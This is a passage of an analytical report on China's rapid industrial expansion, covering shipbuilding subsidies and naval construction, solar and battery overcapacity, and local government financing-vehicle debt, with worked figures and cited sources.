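| Ships completed | January to September 2026 | dwt | 64% |
| New orders | January to June 2026 | CGT | 72% |
| New orders | January to September 2026 | dwt | 82% |
| Ships on order | 26 October 2026 | CGT | 68% |
| Ships on order | End of September 2026 | dwt | 72% |

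Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume. Compensated gross tonnage (CGT) adjusts that volume for the work needed to build each type of ship, which can greatly change a country's share of shipbuilding output. Suppose one country builds ten bulk carriers and another builds five gas carriers, and every ship can carry 100,000 tons. A bulk carrier is mostly a set of large steel holds and might count as 20,000 CGT. A gas carrier needs insulated tanks and complicated piping, so it might count as 80,000. The first country then has two thirds of the deadweight tonnage but only one third of the CGT.

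Chinese yards are closer to the first country and South Korean yards to the second. In the first half of 2026, Chinese yards took 1,131 orders for a total of 31 million CGT, or about 27,000 CGT per ship. South Korean yards took 195 orders for about 8 million CGT, or 41,000 per ship, so the average South Korean ship involves roughly 50% more work. South Korea also holds about two thirds of the world's orders for liquefied natural gas carriers. Still, China's share of ships on order is only about four percentage points lower in CGT than in dwt. Chinese yards now build much more than bulk carriers, and by January 2025 they had over 80% of orders for new container ships.

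Orders are a poor guide to output because they change so quickly. Funaiole and Hart found in *Are U.S. Policies Eroding China's Dominance in Shipbuilding?* that China's share of new orders fell below 30% between March and May 2025, when the United States was planning port fees on Chinese-built ships, and recovered to 84% by August. The yards can't have changed much in those months.

### Plans, subsidies and a list of favoured yards

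In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji visited the China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), one of two large state-owned groups, and said China hoped to become the world's largest shipbuilding country by 2015. It did so in 2009, measured in compensated gross tons (CGT), according to *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025). That was seven years after Zhu's announcement, and China already had dozens of working yards in 2002.

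A 2003 marine development plan proposed three shipbuilding regions, centred on the Bohai Sea, Shanghai and Guangdong. The main push came in 2006, with a new five-year plan and a separate shipbuilding plan that set targets of 15 million dwt a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015. Yards met both targets several years early. As with the railways, planners chose the right direction but badly underestimated how fast the industry would grow.

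Twelve provinces named shipbuilding a strategic or "pillar" industry in their plans for 2006 to 2010, and sixteen did so for 2011 to 2015. Jiangsu, the province north of Shanghai, set up dedicated banks to lend to shipyards. Barwick and colleagues sort the subsidies into three kinds. Entry subsidies, such as cheap coastal land and quick licensing, made it cheaper to open a yard. Investment subsidies, such as low-interest loans, made it cheaper to expand one. Production subsidies, including cheap steel and loans to ship buyers, lowered the cost of each ship.

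The government changed course after the financial crisis of 2008, when orders dried up and many of the new yards closed, though some have since reopened. It stopped accepting applications for new yards in 2009. In 2014 it published a "White List" of firms that would get priority for subsidies and bank loans. Barwick and colleagues count 60 firms on the original list, while Funaiole and colleagues count 51. In 2019 the government merged CSSC with the other state-owned group, the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation, twenty years after separating them.

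### What the subsidies bought

Governments rarely publish their shipbuilding subsidies, so Barwick and colleagues inferred them. They combined annual accounts from Chinese firms with records of orders, deliveries and backlogs at 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards from 1998 to early 2014. They then built a model in which each Chinese yard decides every three months how many tons to build, whether to stay in business and how much to invest, while other companies decide whether to open new yards.

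In the model, a yard takes on work until the last ton only just pays for itself:

price + output × change in price from one more ton = cost of one more ton

The middle term is negative because extra ships push the price down. But no yard is large enough for this to matter much, so ship prices stay close to the cost of building. If Chinese yards after 2006 took orders at prices below their earlier costs, the researchers attribute the difference to production subsidies. They likewise treat a burst of new yards as evidence that opening a yard had become cheaper. They estimate that subsidies covered 51% to 64% of the cost of entry in the main shipbuilding provinces from 2006 to 2008.

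The right-hand column below shows the long-run gain in Chinese shipyards' profits per 100 yuan of subsidy, for each of the three kinds of subsidy alone and for all three together.

| Subsidy | Estimated total, 2006–13 | Extra profit per 100 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 431 billion yuan | 32 yuan |
| Production | 156 billion yuan | 50 yuan |
| Investment | 37 billion yuan | 74 yuan |
| All three | 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) | 18 yuan |

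The total equals 46% of the industry's revenue in those years. The combined subsidies did worse than any single subsidy because the entry subsidies attracted weak yards and the others kept them in business. New yards were idle more often than older ones.

The subsidies did expand the industry. In the model, 143 new yards opened between 2006 and 2013 with the subsidies, and 64 would have opened without them. Investment was 80 billion yuan instead of 33 billion, and China's share of the world market was 42% instead of 29%. Funaiole and colleagues cite the market share result as a 42% increase, which is a relative figure. The gain was about 13 percentage points, mostly at the expense of Japanese and South Korean yards.

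By this estimate, China would have become a major shipbuilder anyway, though more slowly. Low wages must have helped. The OECD reports that in the early 2000s, labour in Chinese manufacturing cost roughly a twentieth as much as in the main rival countries.

These estimates depend on the model, and some of the "subsidy" may just be faster paperwork. They are also far higher than the OECD's count of $21.3 billion in subsidies to Chinese shipbuilders from 2010 to 2024, or about 2.5% of revenue. Most of the gap arises because Barwick and colleagues found that 90% of the support came in 2006–08, before the OECD's figures begin. The remaining 10% works out at about $1.8 billion a year for 2009–13, not far from the OECD's average of $1.4 billion. A CSIS estimate of $132 billion for 2010 to 2018 is much higher, at least partly because it includes shipping companies.

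Profit is the wrong test of subsidies for a government in a hurry. Barwick and colleagues also estimate that each yuan of production or investment subsidy raised the industry's revenue by about 1.5 yuan, and that the extra ships lowered freight rates and added about 5% to China's trade. Entry subsidies took the largest share of the money but look wasteful even when judged by revenue. Since 2019 ten yards have built half of China's merchant tonnage, so a mobilizing government would probably do better to enlarge good yards than to attract hundreds of new ones.

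Subsidies also return more in a slump, when yards have idle docks and workers, than in a boom, when yards are near capacity and each extra ship costs more to build. In another simulation, production and investment subsidies returned 70 yuan per 100 spent during the slump of 2009–13 but only 38 during the boom of 2006–08, and Chinese yards are in a boom again in 2026.

### The yard, the ship and the queue

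The time needed to get a new ship includes building it, and may also include building the yard and waiting for a free place in the yard's schedule.

More than 30 new shipyards a year opened in China during the boom. In 2009 officials began refusing new applications but let companies finish approved projects. Fifteen yards opened that year, and openings had almost stopped within a couple of years. This suggests that most yards took no more than about two years from approval to opening, though the estimate is rough and some ship-repair firms could still move into shipbuilding.

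Other countries have expanded shipbuilding quickly in wartime. The United States built enormous capacity in both world wars and then dismantled it, according to Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024), in *Industrial Policy*. American yards became much more productive during the Second World War. Research has attributed about half of that gain to additional equipment, although economists used to credit workers' growing experience. Spending on equipment can therefore replace some of that experience, at least when yards build simple ships in large numbers.

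Construction starts when workers cut the first steel plates. They weld the plates into large blocks, join the blocks in a dry dock, float the hull out and finish the ship at a quay. This takes roughly a year for a standard bulk carrier and often two years or more for a large gas carrier. The dry dock is usually the scarcest part of the yard, so a customer's delivery date depends on the ship's place in the dock's schedule, called a slot.

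Suppose a yard has one dock and each ship spends three months in it, so the yard delivers four ships a year. If it already has 16 on order, a new customer will wait more than four years for a ship that takes 15 months to build.

China's orderbook shows the same effect on a national scale. At the end of 2025 it stood at 274.42 million dwt, so

274.42 million dwt / 53.69 million dwt a year = 5.1 years

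In 2026 yards have been completing ships at an annual rate of about 77 million dwt. At that pace they would finish their existing orders in three and a half years, by the middle of 2029, which fits shipping companies' reports that slots were booked only into 2029. The estimate of early 2031 is later because it doesn't allow for growth in output.

New orders have since made the queue longer. In the first nine months of 2026 Chinese yards took orders for 175 million dwt, three times what they completed, and the orderbook reached 399 million dwt, more than five years of work even at the faster pace. Some yards' orders now stretch towards 2030, according to Zou. To deliver everything by the end of 2030, the yards would have to complete about 94 million dwt a year, a fifth more than in 2026. Some are expanding, including Hengli Heavy Industry, which planned in January to invest another 13.5 billion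 yuan ($2 billion).

In an emergency the government could move its own orders to the front of the queue. In the example above, a state order would take 15 months instead of four years if the design, steel and engines were ready. Other customers would get their ships later, and over two thirds of China's output by CGT goes to foreign owners. A full orderbook would therefore delay a navy less than a shipping company. It also keeps trained welders and engineers employed.

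### How fast China builds warships

Twelve CSSC yards build nearly all of China's modern warships. Funaiole and colleagues report that the four busiest, in Dalian, Guangzhou and Shanghai, launched at least 39 warships from 2019 to 2023, or about eight a year, with a combined displacement of over 550,000 tons.

China's navy has commissioned about 35 destroyers of a single design, the Type 052D, since 2014, according to Army Recognition, or roughly three a year. The Tribune counts seven in 2025 alone. The first, the *Kunming*, entered service in March 2014, 19 months after its launch in August 2012. Including work on the hull before launch, it probably took around three years to build. If later ships took about as long, yards needed some 20 under construction at once to finish seven in a year.

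Aircraft carriers take much longer. Satellite photographs from spring 2019 showed hull sections of China's third carrier, the *Fujian*, at the Jiangnan yard in Shanghai. The yard launched the ship in June 2022, and the navy commissioned it in November 2025. Construction took at least six and a half years, more than half of it after launch. The *Fujian* was Jiangnan's first carrier, since China's first two came from Dalian, and the first Chinese carrier to launch aircraft with catapults.

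China's fourth aircraft carrier was still under construction in August 2026 (Trevithick, *China's Next Aircraft Carrier Is Taking Shape*, 2026). Analysts cited in *China's fourth aircraft carrier, bigger than others and nuclear-powered, nears completion* (Defense News, 2026) expect it to emerge as early as 2027. It will probably be larger than the *Fujian* and be China's first nuclear-powered carrier.

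China's navy passed the US Navy in number of ships between 2015 and 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025). It had 351 ships in 2022, compared with 294 for the United States, and the US Navy estimates it will have about 425 in 2030. That would be growth of 2.4% a year, a rate that would double the fleet in 29 years. The count understates the build-up because new ships replace older and often smaller ones. Even so, the Chinese navy has grown much more slowly than merchant shipbuilding did in the 2000s.

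This is why comparisons of total shipbuilding capacity can mislead. The EurAsian Times' *232 Times Greater Than US Navy, China’s Shipbuilding Prowess Eclipses The Might* repeats a popular figure for China's advantage, 232 to one. By merchant output in 2024, the ratio was even higher, nearly 500 to one, because the United States built only 0.11% of the world's tonnage. But neither ratio is a good measure of warship production, because American yards still build warships.

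### Merchant yards as a military reserve

The strongest reason to count China's merchant yards as a military reserve is that some already share docks and workers with the navy. The dry dock that held the *Fujian* had earlier held a container ship for the French line CMA CGM, according to CSIS's *In the Shadow of Warships*. CSIS's *Murky Waters* describes how merchant orders keep shared production lines busy in peacetime, while naval orders help keep the yards in business during slumps. Steady orders let a yard keep its welders, so it can expand faster than one that has to train new ones.

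Funaiole (2026) argued in testimony to Congress, *Charting a New Course*, that this would be a major advantage in a long war. China could replace lost warships, repair damaged ones, convert merchant ships and use its merchant fleet to carry troops and supplies. It is already preparing for some of this. Since 2015, Chinese technical standards have required new ships for its own merchant fleet to meet certain military specifications.

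There is a little historical evidence for a reserve of this kind. Barwick and colleagues found that merchant and naval deliveries each grew severalfold between 2006 and 2013 at 13 CSSC and CSIC subsidiaries that build both. Naval deliveries seem to have accelerated after the financial crisis, when merchant orders were scarce. The yards may have moved idle docks and workers to naval work, or the navy may simply have wanted more ships by then. The researchers call the evidence suggestive because data on military production are thin.

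The twelve yards that build warships produced 17% of China's merchant tonnage from 2019 to 2024, and 295 other yards produced the rest. Funaiole and colleagues found no direct evidence of warship construction at CSSC's 23 other yards, though these could supply parts and staff. Yards owned by other state companies lack the facilities, security and cleared personnel for sensitive work. Private and foreign-owned yards, which build 36% of the tonnage, have even weaker ties to warship building.

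An extra dock also doesn't supply the equipment that goes into a warship. Funaiole and colleagues cite an estimate that one aircraft carrier gives a yard as much work as ten bulk carriers or supertankers. They also give unofficial estimates of $6–8 billion for the *Fujian*, against $130–140 million for a supertanker, so the carrier cost as much as about 50 supertankers. Both comparisons are rough, but if they are about right, only around a fifth of the carrier's cost went on the kind of work a merchant yard does. The rest would have paid for equipment such as catapults, radars and weapons, which come from other factories with their own limits.

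Engines show how long such a dependence can last. Funaiole cites records of 144 French-designed diesel engines for 72 small Type 056 warships, and 66 engines, probably German-designed, for 33 Type 052D destroyers. Chinese factories made them under licence, so a foreign embargo wouldn't necessarily stop production. But China, with the world's largest shipbuilding industry, was still using foreign designs for a key part of its main destroyer. Large cargo ships also use diesels, but usually a single huge, slow engine that is unsuitable for a destroyer.

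Trained crews may be even harder to find. A destroyer needs nearly 300 sailors, so the seven commissioned in 2025 required about 2,000, many of them specialists in radar, missiles or engineering. A tanker has a crew of a few dozen, whose experience covers only part of the work on a warship.

Merchant yards would probably help most with simpler jobs, such as repairing hulls, converting car ferries and building barges. Satellite images from January 2025 show a barge at the Longxue shipbuilding base in Guangzhou with a long extendable ramp, probably for landing troops. A yard could build many of these barges in the time it takes to finish one destroyer. Destroyers ordered on the first day of a war would arrive after about three years, or perhaps two with absolute priority, which is too late for a short war.

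### Japan and South Korea did it first

Other countries have risen to the top of this industry with similar policies. The figures below for Japan and South Korea come from Barwick and colleagues, and those for China come from CSIS. The figures don't all measure output the same way, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Country | Starting share of world output | Later share | Time |
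|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.7% in 1949 | 48% in 1970 | 21 years |
| South Korea | under 1% in the early 1970s | 28% in 1995 | over 20 years |
| China | under 5% in 2000 | just over 53% in 2025 | 25 years |

China gained shipbuilding market share about as fast as Japan had, at roughly two percentage points a year. Japan did this as a democracy, with cheap state loans, export credits and protection from foreign competition.

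South Korea's rise has even more in common with China's. Like China's, its government chose shipbuilding as a strategic industry and supported it with cheap loans. It also used debt guarantees and direct investment. Security was one motive, because the United States had withdrawn a third of its troops from the country in 1971. South Korea exported 78% of its ships in 1995, so it didn't depend on a large home market. Companies outside China also build both merchant ships and warships. Most makers of sophisticated ships do, including South Korea's DSME, according to The Maritime Executive's *CSIS* (2022).

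The two countries differed most in how they expanded. South Korea concentrated on building very large ships in a few big yards owned by conglomerates such as Hyundai and Samsung. China let hundreds of companies enter the industry and spent the following decade trying to consolidate them. China's approach produced far more tonnage, but China also had a much larger world market to sell to.

State support for shipbuilding has often failed. South Korea's first attempt, in the 1960s, failed, and so did Brazil's in the late 1970s. The United States has protected its shipbuilders for generations, and until the 1980s it paid 30% to 50% of their construction costs, but they have never been competitive in peacetime.

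## Correcting for overcapacity

Many of the Chinese shipyards that opened in the boom of the 2000s later closed, although shipyards in China have more orders than they can handle in 2026. Solar and battery companies have also built far more factories than they could use. Overcapacity means having factory capacity well above what companies can sell at a price that covers their costs. It makes past growth look faster than it was, but it may also leave a government with spare factories in an emergency.

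### Why cities and companies build too much

Suppose the central government names solar panels as a priority when customers want another 100 GW a year. Twenty cities each attract a company. Each company hopes to win a tenth of the new market, so it builds a 10 GW factory. Together the factories can make twice the additional panels customers want, although each decision looked sensible on its own. Each city gets the jobs and taxes from its own factory, while the resulting fall in prices hurts producers across the country. Cheap land and loans make the problem worse by making a factory look profitable with fewer customers.

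Something like this happened after 2020, when China promised that its carbon emissions would peak and then fall to net zero. According to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, local governments then offered solar companies land, tax breaks and finance, and companies invested heavily in repetitive, low-quality factories. Spending on solar factories almost doubled in 2023, to about 950 billion yuan, according to Myllyvirta and Schaepe's *Clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth* (2026). Module prices halved that year. Companies still spent 506 billion yuan ($70 billion) on solar factories in 2025, when about half of the existing capacity was idle.

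In most industries, losses eventually force the weakest companies to close. Subsidies slow this down, and the OECD concludes that they helped keep investment going in China's solar industry regardless of market conditions. Even without subsidies, a company can lose less by producing at a loss than by stopping. A solar panel might cost 70 yuan to make, of which 60 goes on materials, power and wages and 10 on the factory. If the price falls to 65 yuan, the company loses 5 yuan on every panel it sells. But it would lose 10 yuan for every panel it stopped making, because it has already paid for the factory or still owes the bank for it.

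### How to recognize overcapacity

Some spare capacity is normal, because machines need maintenance and companies build ahead of expected busy seasons or market growth. Low utilization also doesn't prove that an industry has too many factories. A new battery plant may need years to reach its nameplate output, even if customers would buy every cell it could make.

Falling prices are an ambiguous sign of overcapacity too, because solar panels and batteries have become cheaper to make. A better test is whether prices are below the cost of production and whether the leading companies are losing money along with the weaker ones. If they are, and half the industry's machines are idle, it almost certainly has overcapacity. If the leading companies are making good profits, the idle machines may just belong to newcomers.

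### Solar factories at half speed

Myllyvirta and Schaepe estimate that Chinese factories could make about 1,200 GW of solar panels a year by late 2025, while the world installed about 650 GW that year. Amy Fang (2026), of the consultancy InfoLink, estimates that in 2025 polysilicon plants ran at an average of 44% of capacity, wafer plants at 54% and module plants at 47%. Polysilicon plants reached only 56% in their busiest month. Producers still made more polysilicon than their customers used, and by early 2026 they had up to 600,000 tonnes in stock, enough for about 316 GW of panels.

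Between 2021 and 2025, prices fell by 76% for polysilicon, 83% for wafers, 71% for cells and 62% for modules, according to Caixin Global's *China’s New Solar Power Capacity to Drop for First Time* (2026). These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of overcapacity, because polysilicon was scarce and very expensive in 2021 and technology has improved since then. But in 2024, prices were below the break-even point for several Chinese manufacturers, according to the OECD.

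The leading companies are losing money too. Profit margins at the world's largest listed solar manufacturers were around 10% from 2015 to 2023 and turned negative in 2024, despite record sales, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* (2026). China's five largest solar companies cut their workforce by over 30% that year, and CSIS counts more than 40 smaller firms that went bankrupt, were acquired or left the industry.

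The losses continued in 2026. Six of the biggest companies together lost about 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026). Five of the six lost less in the third quarter than in the second, so the worst may be over.

China's solar industry has corrected for overcapacity before. In 2009 and 2010 its companies borrowed heavily to expand and exported 90% of what they made. Then European governments cut their solar subsidies and the United States imposed anti-dumping duties. By July 2012 more than 50 Chinese manufacturers had closed, according to a Suntech executive cited in PV Tech's *Point taken* (2012). Suntech collapsed the next year, and CSIS puts the number of firms that stopped operating in the hundreds. The government rescued the industry by setting ambitious targets for installing panels in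 China, and the country kept its ability to make them despite the closures.

### Beijing's campaign against the price war

Chinese officials call the current price war "involution", meaning competition so intense that it harms the whole industry. They have been trying to stop it since mid-2024. In July 2025 the industry ministry met 14 solar executives, and in August the leading polysilicon producers announced plans to cut production by a third, according to PV Tech's *China to add 180-240GW of new solar PV capacity in 2026* (2026). By December producers had set up a company with 3 billion yuan of capital to buy and close inefficient polysilicon plants.

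In January 2026 China's antitrust regulator halted the buyout because it might create a monopoly (Caixin Global, 2026). In August eight polysilicon producers publicly promised not to sell below a cost benchmark (Zhang, 2026). In October eight producers met privately to discuss how to curb below-cost sales and reduce output, presumably because the August promise hadn't worked (*Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply*, 2026).

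The campaign has had some effect. Module capacity shrank by 5% in 2025, and growth in the other stages slowed to between 7% and 11%. But more than two years of official pressure have not ended the price war, and one regulator blocked a plan that CSIS lists among the government's own efforts to speed up consolidation. This is evidence against the view of China as a command economy. Officials seem to find it much easier to get factories built than closed, though they might act more forcefully in a war.

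### Batteries: a surplus that orders may have absorbed

In 2024 China's battery capacity was twice domestic demand and 20% above world demand, according to Rhodium Group's *China Global Clean Tech Investment Dashboard* (2025). The IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025* gives a much larger surplus, with world capacity at more than three times demand. The IEA's figure includes factories outside China, but they are too few to explain the gap. The two organizations probably also differ in how they count new production lines that are not yet making many cells.

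Rhodium found that newly announced domestic investment, in electric-car factories as well as battery plants, fell by 90% from its 2021–22 boom. Actual spending on battery factories alone fell much less, by about 36% in 2024, and rose by 35% in 2025, according to Myllyvirta and Schaepe. Companies were apparently announcing few new projects in China while still paying for earlier ones. In 2024, their announced investment in foreign factories exceeded their investment at home for the first time.

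The market then changed quickly, mostly because of large batteries that store electricity for power grids. Chinese companies made over 400 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage batteries in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. By September, storage-battery factories were running at over 90% of capacity on average, according to *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes* (Xiao, 2026). The table compares them with solar factories.

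| | Solar, 2025 | Storage batteries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 44% to 54%, depending on the stage | over 90% |
| Prices | 62% to 83% below 2021 | up about 36% from early 2025 to mid-2026 |
| Profits | large losses at leading companies | smaller companies profitable again |

The last entry comes from Xiao (2026), *Interim reports of CATL, EVE, REPT and other listed Chinese BESS players*. Prices rose partly because demand was strong and partly because raw materials became more expensive. A 2% tax on batteries has pushed prices up further since September.

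The surplus has shrunk for batteries of all kinds. SMM's *Global Lithium-ion Battery Industry Navigates Capacity Switch Between ESS and EV* (2026) puts world production at over 2,100 GWh in 2025 and forecasts over 3,300 GWh in 2026. The world had a little over 4,000 GWh of capacity at the end of 2025, so production would rise from about half of that capacity to about 80%, which is close to the level a healthy industry might have.

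It may not last. Chinese companies planned to add more than 800 GWh of storage-battery capacity in 2026, which would bring the total to between 1,200 and 1,500 GWh by the end of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Energy Storage Cell Sector Set for Years of Capacity Clearing* (2026). At the production rate of early 2026, utilization would then be

800 GWh / 1,200 to 1,500 GWh = 53% to 67%

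Production is still growing, so the true figure will probably be higher. But much of the demand comes from abroad, and tariffs or a war could cut off those exports. China installed only 59 GWh of storage in the first half of 2026, its first half-year decline, while overseas orders rose 83%, according to *China's half-year energy storage deployments post first-ever decline to 22GW/59GWh* (Xiao, 2026). Those installations equal about 15% of what China's factories made, although some of the rest will have gone into Chinese projects that weren't finished by June.

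Officials now require approval for new battery-cell projects, which suggests that they expect another glut. China's five largest solar manufacturers have all entered the storage business, perhaps to escape overcapacity in solar, and they may be adding to overcapacity in storage.

### Shipyards that closed and reopened

Surplus capacity can take years to show up in production figures. After ship orders crashed in 2008, world output of completed ships kept rising until 2011 because yards still had years of earlier orders to fill.

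Some of the closed yards have reopened or are reopening. The shipbroker BRS counts at least seven, according to Naftemporiki's *Chinese shipyards' aggressive production expansion in 2025*. China Merchants, a state-owned group, has revived yards in Qingdao, Nanjing and Wuhan, and other companies have revived one in Jiangsu and one in Ningbo. Companies are now mostly buying and upgrading old sites, whereas in the 2000s they built hundreds of new ones.

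Seven reopened yards are few compared with the 143 that opened between 2006 and 2013 in Barwick and colleagues' model. More than a dozen working yards are also expanding, and they probably matter more. China's output rose by 10.5% in 2025, which is good growth but far slower than in the 2000s, when output doubled every two years. The reopened yards are fairly good evidence that docks can survive a long slump, but they also needed new owners with money, managers and customers.

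### How much speed disappears

Solar wafers are a good example of how overcapacity distorts growth, because nearly all come from China. InfoLink estimates that factories made about 656 GW of wafers in 2025. For 2020, we assume they ran at two thirds of capacity and made 160 GW.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | 240 GW | 1,500 GW | 44% | 23 months |
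| Output | 160 GW (assumed) | 656 GW | 33% | 29 months |

The doubling time is about half a year longer when measured by output instead of capacity. The difference is larger in gigawatts. Capacity rose by 1,260 GW but output rose by only about 500 GW, so the expansion is 60% smaller when measured by output.

The growth rate changes less because low utilization affects it only if utilization has fallen. Output in 2025 was 44% of year-end capacity. If the share had also been 44% in 2020, output would have grown exactly as fast as capacity. If it had been 80%, output would have doubled every 34 months. The IEA found that China's solar production grew thirteenfold in a decade, to almost 500 GW a year. That is a doubling time of 32 months, so the estimate of 29 months is at least plausible.

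Chinese solar output grew very fast even after the correction. The growth rate of capacity somewhat overstates how fast output grew, but treating capacity itself as output overstates production by a factor of two.

### Waste or a reserve?

A sceptic could conclude that much of the rapid construction was wasted, because companies spent hundreds of billions of yuan on factories that nobody needed, and the engineers and machine makers could have worked on something else. The losses may also slow future progress. According to the IEA, solar manufacturers cut their research spending by around 25% between 2022 and 2024, mostly in China.

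The opposite view, that idle factories are a reserve a mobilizing government could use at once, has some merit. If China's 1,100 GW of module factories went from 47% utilization to 90%, they would make almost 1,000 GW a year instead of about 520, without any new factories. The polysilicon stockpile alone would cover about seven months of production at the 2025 rate. Storage battery output made a similar jump, doubling within a year when orders arrived, although some of the extra cells came from new lines.

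The argument works only if the government wants what those factories make. More solar panels would help to power an economy full of robots and data centres, as long as the grid could take the electricity. But the furnaces and wire saws in a wafer factory can't make gearboxes or missiles. The building and its power supply could be reused, though this may save less time than it seems, because Ford needed 8 to 10 months to convert its Louisville plant and Chinese companies usually build a new factory in 10 to 12 months.

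Battery factories are more flexible, at least in switching between kinds of battery. SMM reports that changing a line to another cell model takes two to four weeks and costs about $140,000 on average. Lines that stack flat sheets, as BYD's do, can make cells of almost any capacity. Most of the others wind the sheets around a core, and the size of the core limits them to certain models. A government building military trucks or robots could therefore get many of the batteries quickly if the designs used cells the factories already made. It would have to take many of them from existing customers, because fewer factories are idle in 2026.

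Shipyards are the most adaptable of the three, since the same dock can be used to build a tanker, a ferry or a landing barge. But the yards are full too, and the government would gain more from putting its own orders first than from reopening the few yards that are still closed.

Idle equipment also loses value as technology changes. By April 2025, after the switch to n-type solar cells, PV Tech was describing the older type, PERC, as "all but obsolete" in Europe. This would matter less in an emergency. According to CSIS, average PERC cells converted 21.8% of sunlight into electricity in 2018 and average cells of the main n-type design converted 25.4% in 2024, so an old factory's panels would still produce about 86% as much power from the same area. Few customers would choose them at today's prices, but a government short of electricity might want them, if the owner hadn't already scrapped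 the machines.

Skills probably disappear faster than equipment. To expand again, the solar companies that laid off nearly a third of their staff in 2024 would have to rehire those people or train new ones. A factory running at half speed keeps its engineers and suppliers, while a closed one has nobody to adjust its machines, so capacity at working factories should count for much more than capacity at closed ones.

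The skill of building factories could fade as well. The IEA's *Recent trends* estimates that meeting demand over the next decade will take only 40% of the peak investment of 2023, because the world already has so many solar and battery plants. Construction crews can move to other work, but companies that make specialized machines for these plants may have to shrink. China might then have plenty of spare factories for its current products but fewer people ready to equip new factories.

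## Correcting for debt

Solar companies that built too much have lost money or closed, while Chinese cities that built too much are mostly still paying for it with new loans. This debt could matter to a forecast because it may mean that China built quickly by building things that weren't worth their cost, and because it may leave the government less able to build as quickly again.

### How a city pays for an industrial park

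Chinese cities borrow through local government financing vehicles (LGFVs) because the law long barred most of them from borrowing directly. According to *China's Pace of Shutting Down Local Gov’t Financing Vehicles Speeds Up* (Chen, 2026), a government starts an LGFV by giving it budget money, land, shares or other assets. The LGFV can then offer lenders some security.

Suppose a city wants to build an industrial park and a road to it for 1 billion yuan. Its LGFV borrows the whole sum for five years at 5% interest, partly from a state-owned bank and partly by selling bonds. The city doesn't sign a guarantee, but lenders assume it would rescue the company, because a default would make borrowing more expensive for everything else the city owns.

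The park earns only 20 million yuan a year because the city keeps rents low to attract factories. Interest is 50 million, so the LGFV falls short by 30 million a year, or 150 million over five years. The city plans to cover this shortfall and repay the loan by selling land for housing beside the new road.

| Million yuan | Land sells as planned | Land sales are 60% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Income from land | 1,200 | 480 |
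| Loan plus interest shortfall | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Left over or missing | 50 left over | 670 missing |

If land sales fall short, the LGFV takes out a new loan of 670 million yuan to finish repaying the old one. Interest on the new loan is 33.5 million a year, still more than the rent, so the debt keeps growing even if the company builds nothing else. But the builders finish the park on the same day in both cases, so its construction time doesn't show whether the city could afford it.

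### How much local governments owe

China's finance ministry put total government debt at 102.5 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, or 73.2% of GDP, according to 盧's *中國稱去年政府負債率73.2％ IMF質疑太低* (2026). Global Times' *Here is why China’s debt level won’t limit macro policy space* (2026) divides this into 41.2 trillion of central government debt, 54.8 trillion of official local government debt and 6.5 trillion of "hidden" local debt. Hidden debt is the ministry's term for off-budget borrowing that local governments have explicitly backed.

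The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses a much wider definition in its latest annual review, *People’s Republic of China* (2026). It counts all the interest-bearing debt of LGFVs that have issued listed bonds, which came to 71.4 trillion yuan in 2025, or 50.9% of GDP. It adds 10.2 trillion yuan (7.3% of GDP) for government-guided investment funds and special construction funds.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Trillion yuan | Share of GDP |
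|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry, including hidden debt | 102.5 | 73% |
| IMF, counting about two thirds of LGFV debt | 138.6 | 99% |
| IMF, counting all LGFV debt and the other funds | 177.5 | 127% |

Chinese officials object that money an LGFV borrows for its own business isn't government debt, which is reasonable for a company with, say, a busy toll road. But the IMF finds that LGFVs in general earn too little to cover their operating costs, let alone service their debts. Lenders are probably relying on the government for far more than 6.5 trillion yuan. This is hard for outsiders to check, partly because Beijing has barred most foreign analysts from the Chinese data service Wind since May 2023, according to the Atlantic Council's *Beijing extends and pretends to deal with its mountain of local government*.

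### The debt swap

In November 2024 the government announced that it would refinance 10 trillion yuan of hidden debt between 2024 and 2028. Local governments sell official bonds, under new and existing quotas, and use the money to pay off hidden loans. In the example above, the city would replace the LGFV's 670 million yuan loan with a bond of its own. The city would still have to repay the 670 million, but if the bond pays 2% interest, the yearly interest would fall from 33.5 million to 13.4 million yuan, which the rent can cover.

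By official figures, the clean-up has gone quickly. *China's LGFVs Face Test of Survival After Debt Cleanup* (Cheng, 2026) reports that hidden debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later. Officials told the IMF in December 2025 that they had swapped about 4 trillion, so roughly half of the fall must have come from something else, such as repayment or reclassification.

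The number of LGFVs has fallen even faster. Chen reports a drop of 74% between March 2023 and the end of 2025, and of 92% by September 2026. The IMF puts the starting number at about 18,000, so perhaps 1,400 are left. The others haven't necessarily closed, because an LGFV can leave the official list by clearing its hidden debt, getting its main creditors to agree and giving up borrowing on the government's behalf. Cheng writes that these companies have largely been removed from the list before becoming able to run a real business.

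Local governments have made some of their old debt cheaper and more visible, but they owe more than before. Over the same two years, official local government debt rose by 14 trillion yuan, and the IMF's estimate of LGFV debt rose by 7 trillion. The Atlantic Council also cites an estimate by the rating agency Fitch that the restructured debt was only a quarter of the hidden total.

The swap still helps local governments by lowering their interest costs, giving them longer to repay and letting them settle some overdue bills. Caixin's *China's LGFV Debt Cleanup Eases Pressure on Lower-Level Platforms* (2026) reports that the LGFVs of counties and urban districts remained less indebted on average than those of larger cities in 2025, and treats this as a sign that the relief has eased some of the pressure on them. The IMF worries that companies that have left the list will borrow for local governments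 again, under less scrutiny.

### When land stopped paying

The land sales that were supposed to repay all this have shrunk. After compensating farmers and preparing the sites, local governments had 2.52 trillion yuan from land sales left to spend in 2020 and 1.01 trillion in 2025. LGFV debt grew by half over the same period. Dividing land income by LGFV debt gives

2020: 2.52 trillion / 47.2 trillion = 5.3%

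2025: 1.01 trillion / 71.4 trillion = 1.4%
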